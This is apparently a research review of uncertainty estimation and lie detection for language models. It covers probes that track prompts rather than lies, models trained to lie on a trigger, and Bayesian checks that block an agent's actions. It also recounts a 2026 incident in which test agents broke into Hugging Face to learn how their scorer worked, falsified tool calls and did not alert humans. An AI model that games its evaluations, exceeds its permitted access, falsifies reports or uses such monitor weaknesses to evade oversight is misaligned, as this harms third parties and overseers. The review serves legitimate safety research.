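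Asad and colleagues didn't test models trained to misreport their beliefs. More generally, training can weaken a detector, so good results on one version of a model don't guarantee that the detector will work on the next.

### Whether lying changes token entropy

Lying could make the wording of an answer less predictable, because most questions have more false answers than true ones. Asked for Australia's capital, an honest model might answer Canberra with near certainty. If it had to lie, it might choose Sydney 50% of the time, Melbourne 30% and Perth 20%, which gives an entropy of 1.03 nats. Kumar, Dombrowski and Corlouer found in 2024 that lying language models produce token distributions with higher entropy. On a true/false question, however, there is only one false answer, so the choice of lie adds no entropy.

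The newer evidence doesn't show a consistent effect. On the ethical dilemmas, Asad and colleagues found that average entropy per token was higher under the false-answer prompts than under the neutral prompt by 0.16 to 0.23 for GPT-OSS and 0.04 to 0.08 for GLM, but lower by 0.06 to 0.14 for Qwen. On DeceptionBench and MASK, entropy rose for GPT-OSS, barely changed for GLM and moved in both directions for Qwen. A monitor that treated high entropy as a sign of lying would get the direction wrong on some of these prompts.

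These averages cover the whole response, including the model's reasoning, so they may largely reflect a change in writing style. They also include honest responses to prompts that asked for lies. Within the neutral and persuasive prompts, low token probability detected emergent deception less well than stated belief did, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen and GLM.

Token probability did better on the models with triggers. In five of the six pairings, it separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98, often higher than that of low belief. It can therefore catch some false answers that a model claims to believe, but it failed on the same Qwen adapter where the other signals failed.

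### Probes trained on instructed lies

Researchers have also trained probes specifically to detect deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported some of the best-known results in 2025. According to Kumar, these included an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author, had earlier doubted that Bayesian methods would help much against deception.

Kumar tested whether such results hold under different conditions, using four Google Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset used system prompts to make the model answer factual questions honestly or falsely. The others used role-play that required deception and examples from MASK. Probes trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out questions of the same kind.

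The next table shows how probes for the largest model did when Kumar trained them on one dataset and tested them on another.

| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The lowest score, 0.147 before rounding, is far below chance. A probe trained on factual questions ranked an honest MASK answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one about 85% of the time. Reversing the score wouldn't reliably fix this, because the same test on the 12-billion-parameter model gave 0.753. Retraining the probes at the layers that worked best for the test data didn't help on average.

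A further test suggests why the probes did so well on familiar data. In 29% to 41% of the factual examples labelled "deceptive", the model may have ignored its instructions and answered correctly. For the two models Kumar checked, the probes detected these examples as well as they detected actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more for both. The probes had therefore learned to detect the instruction to lie or the model's response to it, whether or not the model then lied.

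Kumar notes that such a probe might still be useful for detecting an intention to deceive, but thinks the evidence shows it is more likely just detecting the type of prompt. If so, the probe may not work on a model that lies for its own ends, because such a model lies without being prompted to.

The average AUROC also fell, to 0.485, when the prompt asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write in a different style, such as that of a pirate, a child or an academic. Kumar then trained a new probe on four of the eight styles. It scored 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar concluded that the fragility came from narrow training data. That is only part of the explanation, because the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four.

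### Whether deception probes detect uncertainty

If lying makes a model less sure of what to write next, a deception probe might work by detecting that uncertainty. Kumar tested this by estimating the model's next-token probabilities from the layer where the probe worked best and calculating their entropy. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this entropy and the probe's score was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and it was positive in some cases and negative in others. Removing the part of the probe's signal that entropy could explain lowered its AUROC by no more than 0.004.

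The probes therefore depended very little on token entropy, even though they were moderately correlated with it in some cases. But if the probes mainly recognised prompts, the test shows only that prompt recognition doesn't depend on entropy. It doesn't show how spontaneous lying affects a model's uncertainty.

Asad and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded while Qwen and GPT-OSS judged whether a finished response was deceptive. In cross-validation, the probes identified deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. On activations recorded while the models were writing, the same probes did no better than random directions. The test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a trace of deception in those activations, but it shows that a probe trained while a model reads deceptive text may not work while the model writes it.

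### Lies compared with honest mistakes

Comparing lies with honest answers mixes two differences, because a lie is both wrong and contrary to what the model knows. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to isolate the second difference by training two copies of a small GPT-2 model. One learned to answer correctly unless the question contained a trigger, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other learned only the wrong answers, so it was wrong without having been taught the correct ones.

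*Rift* measures how complicated the activations are. The activations for a text form a matrix with one row per token. Any such matrix is a combination of separate patterns, and its singular values σ measure their strength, from strongest to weakest. Residual rank is the share of the total strength outside the top eight:

RR = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / Σ_i σ_i

The idea is that a model needs more patterns when it contradicts what it knows. Residual rank was 0.165 when the trigger made the first model lie and 0.077 for the copy trained only on wrong answers. When ordinary chat models were told to lie in a role-play, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer on every fact tested (18 facts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini).

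Length is a serious confound because a longer text adds rows to the matrix. If every token added an equally strong new pattern, ten tokens would give a residual rank of 0.2 and sixteen would give 0.5, even without a lie. The role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B until their lengths matched. All 20 lies still scored higher than the honest answers, but the difference in residual rank shrank by about a quarter.

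This control helps, but it covers only one small model and 20 facts. The padding was the word "Note:" repeated, which probably adds less variety to the activations than a role-play instruction of the same length. In GPT-2, which the control doesn't cover, the residual rank without the trigger in the prompt was almost identical for correct answers (0.076) and for wrong answers from the copy (0.077). It rose only when the trigger was present. The rise fits a conflict with known facts, but the extra text of the trigger could explain some or all of it.

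Nyoma also told models to hide their lies and found that the lies were just as easy to detect. Those prompts were even longer, and Nyoma didn't control for length in this test. In a separate experiment, Nyoma trained linear probes on one family of models and tested them on another. With matched lengths, probes still transferred well between Qwen and SmolLM2 (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90), but the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near zero. Nyoma couldn't tell whether length had caused the earlier high score or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

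Even if the signal is real, it would be hard to use in a monitor. The perfect results come from pairs in which one answer is known to be a lie, but a real system usually has a single answer and no honest version to compare it with. When answers were not paired, residual rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B was also higher for honest mistakes (0.208) than for correct answers (0.176), so it partly tracked uncertainty. In Phi-3, however, it separated lies from honest mistakes perfectly.

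### Why genuine test cases are scarce

To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the field lacks enough of them. The paper considers several ways around the problem and concludes that each would be valuable but probably insufficient on its own. Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 probe study with Goldowsky-Dill.

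The easiest way to make a model lie is to instruct it to. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used instructions such as "Lie when answering the following question", and also trained models on conversations in which one assistant always lied. Their detector classifies a model's answers to unrelated questions asked after a suspected lie. Yarin Gal and Owain Evans co-wrote the study, so Gal was working on lie detection before OATML published its 2024 paper.

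When researchers instruct a model to lie, they know which answers are lies, but those lies may have little in common with lies the model tells for its own ends. A model that gives a false answer on request has no reason to hide the lie from the person who wrote the prompt. In MASK's example about birds, the user even asks for the conspiracy article, so it isn't obvious whom the model is deceiving.

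Training a model to lie removes the need for an explicit instruction, but it also makes it less certain what the model believes. Smith and colleagues warned that such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports new evidence for this. Liars' Bench labels the answers of its trained adapters by comparing them with the correct ones, so a "lie" in this part of the data is a false answer given after a trigger. If Qwen2.5-72B believes the false answer with 87% confidence, a detector that calls it honest is right, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

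Asad and colleagues report that Cooney and colleagues found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. The detectors may be failing on a more realistic kind of lie, or some of the trained models may not be lying at all. High scores on instructed lies are just as ambiguous, since Kumar's probes achieved them by detecting the conditions under which the model was told to lie. The near-perfect score reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about performance in deployment without results on lies the model was not told to tell.

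Researchers can check a model's belief by reading its reasoning, but Cooney and colleagues note that this is inadequate when the reasoning isn't transparent. Shi and colleagues describe changing the model's incentives instead. A researcher could run the car negotiation twice with the same crash report, once with a bonus for a high price and once without. If the model mentions the crash only when there is no bonus, the researcher has good evidence that it lied to serve a goal, without having told it to lie.

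Collecting enough of these cases may be slow, because models often decline to deceive. Kumar had to drop a planned dataset of models deliberately failing capability tests because the models rarely complied. When Nyoma used social pressure instead of a role-play instruction, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave in on only one of the 27 facts it knew, which left too few lies to test a detector.

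## Using uncertainty to stop or defer an agent's actions

Gal and McAllister wanted uncertainty estimates so that a medical system or a car could stop before it did harm. The same problem arises when language models work as agents, taking actions such as sending payments or editing files over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on its own answers, so a wrong answer can do harm without a person acting on it.

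### The rule for acting or asking

Suppose an action has a probability p of being right. It gains G if it is right and costs L if it is wrong. The agent should act if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and otherwise ask a person:

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

Kalai and colleagues' threshold for answering exam questions is the special case in which G is one point.

Suppose an agent pays invoices. A correct payment saves $10 of a clerk's time, and a payment to the wrong account loses $490, so the agent should pay only if it is more than 98% sure of the account. If the true probability that the account is correct is 90%, the expected gain is $9 and the expected loss is $49, so the agent should ask a clerk. But if it overestimates the probability at 99%, it calculates an expected gain of $9.90 and an expected loss of $4.90, and pays. Such payments lose $40 each on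 average.

The rule also lets overconfident estimates through more easily than cautious ones, since the agent acts when an estimate is too high and asks an unnecessary question when it is too low. Good ranking doesn't fix this, because the rule compares the probability itself with a fixed threshold. That threshold is often near the top of the scale, where stated confidence is crude. A model that states its confidence in multiples of five can clear a 98% threshold only by stating 100%. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of data, since even 150 correct payments in a row would only just rule out an error rate above 2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

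The simple version of the rule assumes that asking is worth nothing. If a question takes $3 of the clerk's time and always leads to the right payment, asking is worth $7, and the agent should act only when it is more than 99.4% confident. Cheap, reliable help therefore raises the threshold. Asking is worth less if questions are expensive or the clerk approves everything without looking.

### Why agents are harder than question answering

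An agent's errors can accumulate. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is about 60%. For the agent to get all 50 right 99% of the time, each step would have to be 99.98% reliable.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic when the agent can recover. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-80B attempt 100 simulated household tasks. A second model, GPT-5.2, judged 856 of the 2,411 steps wrong. If every wrong step had been fatal, almost no task would have succeeded, but Qwen3-80B completed about 68% of the tasks in the main experiment. Many of its mistakes were things like going back to a room it had already searched. The multiplication is a better guide for steps that can't be undone, such as a bank transfer, so an agent has most reason to ask before taking those.

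Instructions to an agent are also often incomplete. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, distinguish uncertainty about which task the user wants from uncertainty caused by missing details. For the first kind, with t for a possible task, x for the conversation so far and y for the response:

p(y | x) = Σ_t p(y | t) p(t | x)

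Suppose a user writes "clear out the old reports", and there is a 60% chance they mean archive and a 40% chance they mean delete. The agent knows how to do both, but its best guess is still wrong 40% of the time, and it could find out which one the user means by asking a single question.

Missing details are common even in short questions. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches are ambiguous. They also cite a test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current agents.

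The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to maintain when an agent can ask the user questions. Uncertainty from an ambiguous question is aleatoric if the agent can't get any information beyond the conversation so far, but it becomes reducible if the agent can ask for clarification. A gap in knowledge can be irreducible in practice if neither the user nor a search can fill it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the boundary depends on which uncertainties the agent will try to reduce.

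Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers disagree about the definitions in much simpler cases. Suppose only two models still fit the data, and one says the answer is certainly yes while the other says it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain plausible. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

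They propose studying which questions an agent should ask and how it should explain its remaining doubts in words. Too many questions will exhaust the user's patience, but an agent that never asks has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. They accept that a number works better than an explanation when another program has to decide whether to stop, as in the rule above. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test an agent that asks better questions.

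Most uncertainty research still concerns single questions and answers, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026). The paper lists difficulties for agents that include choosing an estimator and tracking how uncertainty changes during an interaction. It also notes a lack of detailed benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell at which step an agent should have stopped.

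### Experiments with agents that defer or quit

Piatrashyn and colleagues tested a direct version of deferral. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the system calculates the action's uncertainty from the probabilities of its tokens. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

The average token entropy of the proposed action identified wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the reasoning before it. Even with action entropy, many wrong steps look more certain than right ones. GPT-5.2, not people, labeled the steps.

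Working alone, Qwen3-80B completed 68% of 400 household tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 78%. When Qwen3-80B deferred to GPT-5.2 on its least certain actions, as measured by perplexity, the pair completed 81%. Across their experiments, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferring about 15% of decisions could match the larger model's performance.

But handing over randomly chosen steps raised success to 77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a better model for some of the steps, regardless of which ones, perhaps because an occasional outside decision is enough to break a loop. The four-point gap between uncertainty-based and random deferral is not much larger than the statistical error. In a second environment of grid mazes, the small model's success rate rose from 86% to 95% with uncertainty-based deferral and to 93% with random deferral.

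The threshold in this experiment also has a different purpose from the one in the payment example. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose it to produce a target number of calls to the larger model, so it doesn't account for how much damage an action could do. The household tasks took about 24 steps each, so deferring 15% of those steps to a person instead of the larger model would mean three or four questions per task.

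*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) studied actions with more serious consequences, testing 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important information. In one example, a user asks the agent to give a delivery person named Alice Smith access to a building, but the agent can't be sure which person that is.

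One version of the prompt told agents they could quit. A stricter version told them they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The table compares the stricter version with the ordinary prompt on scales from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
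| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

On average across all models, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely allowing the agents to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a "compulsion to act".

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks yet remained about as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly, which is plausible because the scenarios were designed to go wrong. The study has no matching set of clear, safe tasks, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent quit without good reason. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, did the scoring and may have scored well-explained refusals too highly.

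The study supports the idea that an agent can avoid harm by stopping. It provides less evidence about uncertainty estimation, because the agents quit in response to an instruction, not a measured score. Llama 3.1 8B never followed the instruction.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

In these experiments, the uncertainty estimate comes from the agent's own model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check that estimates the risk of each action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This approach returns to the Bayesian argument, but with a posterior over theories of how the world works instead of over a network's weights.

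Deciding whether to stop an agent's action can be compared to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a danger that only a minority foresees, and the minority may be right. Listening to the most worried member is safe, but then almost any action can look too dangerous. The compromise is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

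Suppose an agent wants to delete a database, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The database is an unused copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some programs still use it | 8% | 30% |
| It is the only copy | 2% | 90% |

The average risk is 4.3%, so a check that blocks actions above 5% would allow the deletion. The proposed check ranks theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept:

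P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over the kept theories of P(harm | theory)

If α is 0.1, the check keeps only the first theory and estimates the risk at 0.1%. At 0.05, it keeps the first two and the estimate is 30%. At 0.01, it keeps all three and the estimate is 90%.

The bound holds whenever the true theory is among those kept, since the highest risk in a group can't be lower than the risk of any member. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory is unlikely to drop out. The chance that misleading evidence ever pushes its probability below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

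This guarantee requires a very small α. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, so the check must include theories with a probability of only about one in 20,000. A second bound, for independent observations from a fixed source, uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. It holds only once there are enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify the amount needed.

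Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. They also assume that the system can calculate the probabilities accurately and has a workable definition of harm.

### What the bound achieved in a simple test

Bengio and colleagues tried the idea in a game with ten options and up to 25 turns. A hidden rule linked each option's features to rewards. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. This setup imitates a situation where profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games for each version of the check.

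With a small α, the check rejected almost every action in the game, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the bound did about as well as an ordinary Bayesian average of the risk over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The limit on each action's risk also matters. If a check allows actions with a 10% chance of harm, and every action carries that risk, the chance of harm at least once in 25 turns is 93%. Even a check that had access to the hidden rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%.

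The paper lists objections to its proposal. Nobody knows how to keep the check from being far too cautious, or how to calculate the required probabilities at real-world scale. A complete theory of the world would be too big to handle, so the bounds would have to work with partial explanations. A neural network would probably have to approximate the probabilities, and its errors could be dangerous. An agent might also learn to find actions that the check wrongly rates as safe.

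Another problem is that an agent may tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm occurs fits the data as well as one that predicts when somebody records harm. If the agent tampers with the records, the second theory begins to fit the data better. A small α keeps both theories under consideration until the first failure, so a system that counts tampering as harm could still try to avoid it.

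*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" that is deliberately not an agent. To keep it from becoming one, developers could give it a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, or restrict it to counterfactual questions. One intended use is as a research tool for building more capable AI safely.

If this worked, it would help with deceptive reports, since a system with no goals has no reason to misstate a risk. But the proposal is only meant to make agency less likely to emerge. Companies also want agents to get work done, so a system that only answers questions would not prevent harm from those agents unless somebody gave it the power to block their actions.

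### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

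Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and most joined the attack in the hope of learning how it worked. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and others that limited what they did, but ethical concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour. A search of the transcripts found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

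The agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they also mistakenly believed it would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

METR did not test any uncertainty method, so we can only infer whether one would have helped. Better-calibrated beliefs about the scorer might have prevented the attack, because an agent with more doubt about the check could have submitted its answer and finished, though it would then have cheated successfully. Doubt also seems to have encouraged the attack, since the agents broke in partly to resolve their uncertainty about the scorer. Telling an agent to gather information when it is unsure is dangerous without limits on how it may do so.

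At least one agent reasoned much as the act-or-ask rule recommends. It dropped a plan to tamper after estimating that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%. The loss it counted was its own failure at the task. This suggests that the agents' more important fault was in which losses they considered, and even a perfectly calibrated p cannot correct an L that leaves out the harm to the victim.

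The option to ask for permission was also badly designed. Agents sometimes asked for permission, but they asked one another. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Another considered reporting a security breach but noted that there was no user to tell. A rule that agents defer to people works only if agents can reach a person and have a reason to do so.

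A separate check of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose might have blocked the attack, since it would not rely on the agents' own priorities. It would hardly have needed a careful estimate of uncertainty, because breaking into another company's servers would count as harmful under almost any plausible theory. Effective isolation could also have prevented the attack, without estimating any probabilities.

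Such a check would also have needed trustworthy records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that agents had falsified, mostly in small tests. These findings are limited because the investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and based some conclusions on samples of 10 to 30. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influenced its actions.

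## The case that the safety rationale was rescued, and the case that it was renamed

Researchers promoted uncertainty estimates as a way to make AI safer, and there are two opposing accounts of what happened to that aim. In the first, the move to language models rescued it by producing methods that work on the systems people use. In the second, researchers kept their tools but changed the goal from preventing harm to making a commercial product more dependable. OATML has published most of the claims behind the first account. The second is reconstructed from remarks by the same researchers and a 2026 critique of the field, none of which contains the full argument.

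### The case that the rationale was rescued

The newer papers cite the same motive as the older ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that learns to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and could do a lot of damage by using them in an office. The paper calls recognising one's own ignorance a key skill in unfamiliar situations. Kuhn and colleagues cited it, along with a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, when they described reliable uncertainty measures as a key problem in building safer AI.

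The most ambitious argument that the safety rationale was rescued is that semantic entropy could help with scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people can't easily check. A detector trained on labelled mistakes is of limited use here because someone must first find the mistakes. Semantic entropy doesn't need those labels, so it can flag an arbitrary answer even if nobody knows the right one. OATML also suggests that varying the question could serve as cross-examination in debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

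OATML had to grade the results, so it tested the method on questions with known answers. The experiments therefore can't show directly that the method works where people can't check the answers. It is reasonable to expect some of the benefit to carry over, because a model that is guessing should give varying answers whether or not a person knows the right one. The cross-examination idea is a suggestion for future work.

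The original rationale also assumed that a system has some information about its own ignorance. OATML saw its results as evidence that language models have more of this information than Kadavath and colleagues had argued.

The new methods also work on far more systems. Full Bayesian networks never became practical at chatbot scale, but OATML ran the discrete version of semantic entropy on GPT-4 using only the text it returned. This matters for safety because a safeguard that requires a special network can't protect people who use ordinary ones. But a successful test on GPT-4 doesn't show that OpenAI or anyone else uses the method in a product.

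### The case that it was renamed

According to the 2024 paper's abstract, unreliability "prevents adoption in diverse fields" and the method opens up new uses for language models. The abstract also mentions the risk to life in radiology. The University of Oxford's announcement described hallucinations as a critical factor holding back wider adoption, and Gal called reliability "the biggest bottleneck". A company with no interest in AI safety would also want a better product for these reasons.

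In the same announcement, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". In its blog post, OATML claimed only that users could be "moderately confident" of ruling out a careless error. If Farquhar is right, semantic entropy misses the most dangerous failures, even when it does well on trivia questions.

This is strong evidence that semantic entropy doesn't solve the main safety problem, but OATML never claimed it did. The original rationale also covered failures other than the worst ones. Gal's radiology example was about a system that guesses without warning the physician, which is close to a confabulation. Frequent careless errors could also do more total harm in a hospital than rare systematic ones.

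Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), at Arizona State University, make a broader criticism in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. They argue that most current methods measure whether a model is consistent with itself rather than whether it is right. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and related methods estimate the number of groups from a network of similarities between answers. The researchers also include P(True), arguing that the activations for answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. All these methods can give a good score to a false answer that the model repeats consistently, which the researchers say creates a "deceptive sense of safety".

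Their argument is convincing for methods that compare samples, but weaker for P(True). A model computes P(True) from its activations, so answers with very different scores should have different activations whether or not the score tracks the truth. Their data also complicate the claim that the methods are essentially the same. They listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarity between semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.080. With 1,000 questions, their two lists of 100 would share about 15 questions, while random lists would share about 10. Such different lists are a good reason not to trust any one method blindly, but they also suggest that the methods measure different things.

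Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection that an uncertainty score should measure a model's confidence even when the model is wrong. They reply that a score that accurately measures confidence in a hallucination is useless for reducing risk. They exempt ensembles, which compare different models, and probes trained on correctness labels, which they recommend, so their criticism applies to only some of the work that followed the move to language models.

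They also want tougher tests. A detector would have to catch confident errors while flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, where Pawar and colleagues allowed 1% to 15%. Another proposal is to judge uncertainty scores through conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. A developer uses graded questions to find how large the sets must be to include the right answer, for example, 90% of the time. If a score often rates wrong answers as confident, the sets must be larger to reach 90%, so their size reveals a weakness that agreement among samples would hide. The 90% guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the graded ones, so unfamiliar inputs remain a problem.

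### When a partial safeguard helps

Whether wider adoption is good for safety depends on what the uncertainty score replaces. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector flags 200, including 60 of the wrong ones. Staff catch 90% of the wrong answers they check.

| Practice | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 100 |
| Staff check only flagged answers | 46 |
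| Staff check every answer | 10 |

If nobody checked the answers before, the detector prevents more than half of the errors. If staff used to check every answer and now check only flagged ones, more than four times as many errors get through. If a hospital adopts a model only because the detector is available, the total number of errors could also increase, even if the detector works as advertised.

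### How papers from 2016 to 2026 justify the work

If the safety rationale was only renamed, the papers' stated reasons might show when. Three later works extend the comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys methods, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) surveys ways to use uncertainty while a model is working, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) covers models that take actions.

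| Year | Work | Part of the text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Section on changed conditions | Systems can be confidently wrong in new conditions and do harm |
| 2023 | Kuhn and colleagues | Abstract | Knowing when to trust an answer |
| 2023 | Kuhn and colleagues | Introduction | Building safer AI systems |
| 2024 | OATML | Abstract | Unreliability prevents adoption and can endanger patients |
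| 2024 | OATML | Introduction | Overseeing answers that people might find plausible |
| 2025 | *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | Conclusion | Reliability in high-stakes applications |
| 2026 | *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* | Introduction | Trustworthiness, better reasoning and less reward hacking |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Abstract | A safeguard for high-stakes uses, which current methods fail to provide |
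| 2026 | *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* | Impact statement | Safer deployment, because agents can abstain, ask for help or defer to people |

These texts still discuss safety. The 2026 paper on agents repeats Gal's rationale almost unchanged, but adds that uncertainty estimates are "decision-support signals rather than safety guarantees". It also warns that training may weaken an uncertainty signal without fixing the underlying cause. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* connects uncertainty to reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the task), which Gal treated in 2016 as a different branch of AI safety.

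The renaming account gets some support from where researchers state their reasons. Kuhn and colleagues and OATML put trust and adoption in their abstracts, and mention safer AI or scalable oversight only in the main text. Kirchhof and colleagues wrote about agents in 2025, but they name only transparency and accessibility as benefits in their impact statement. This may reflect a change of priorities, or researchers may have been writing for a wider audience.

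The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers a few texts and uses different parts of them. Authors can make claims about society in an impact statement that would not fit in an abstract. "Safety" and "reliability" also overlap heavily in this field. Gal's thesis used "AI safety" for the danger of a scan-reading system misleading a physician, and OATML's 2024 abstract used "unreliability" for much the same danger.

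### What *Safetywashing* measured

A stricter test is whether research improves something that wouldn't improve anyway as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to popular safety benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress. The paper's lead author is Richard Ren of the Center for AI Safety, not the Jie Ren who worked on selective generation at Google.

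They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale and combined them in a weighted sum:

capability of model i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

B_ij is the result of model i on benchmark j. Principal component analysis sets the weights w_j so that the combined scores vary as much as possible across models. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

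They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the middle two, the correlation is 80%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT.

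About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table shows the results most relevant to uncertainty research. It compares the two calibration measures with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, instead of with the capabilities score.

| Benchmark or measure | Correlation for chat models |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% |
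| RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

RMS calibration error is like expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average. In image classifiers, its correlation with accuracy was even lower, at 15.2%, while the Brier score's correlation was 98.5%.

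The two measures differ because part of a good Brier score comes from accuracy alone, so two perfectly calibrated models can have very different Brier scores. A developer could therefore present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

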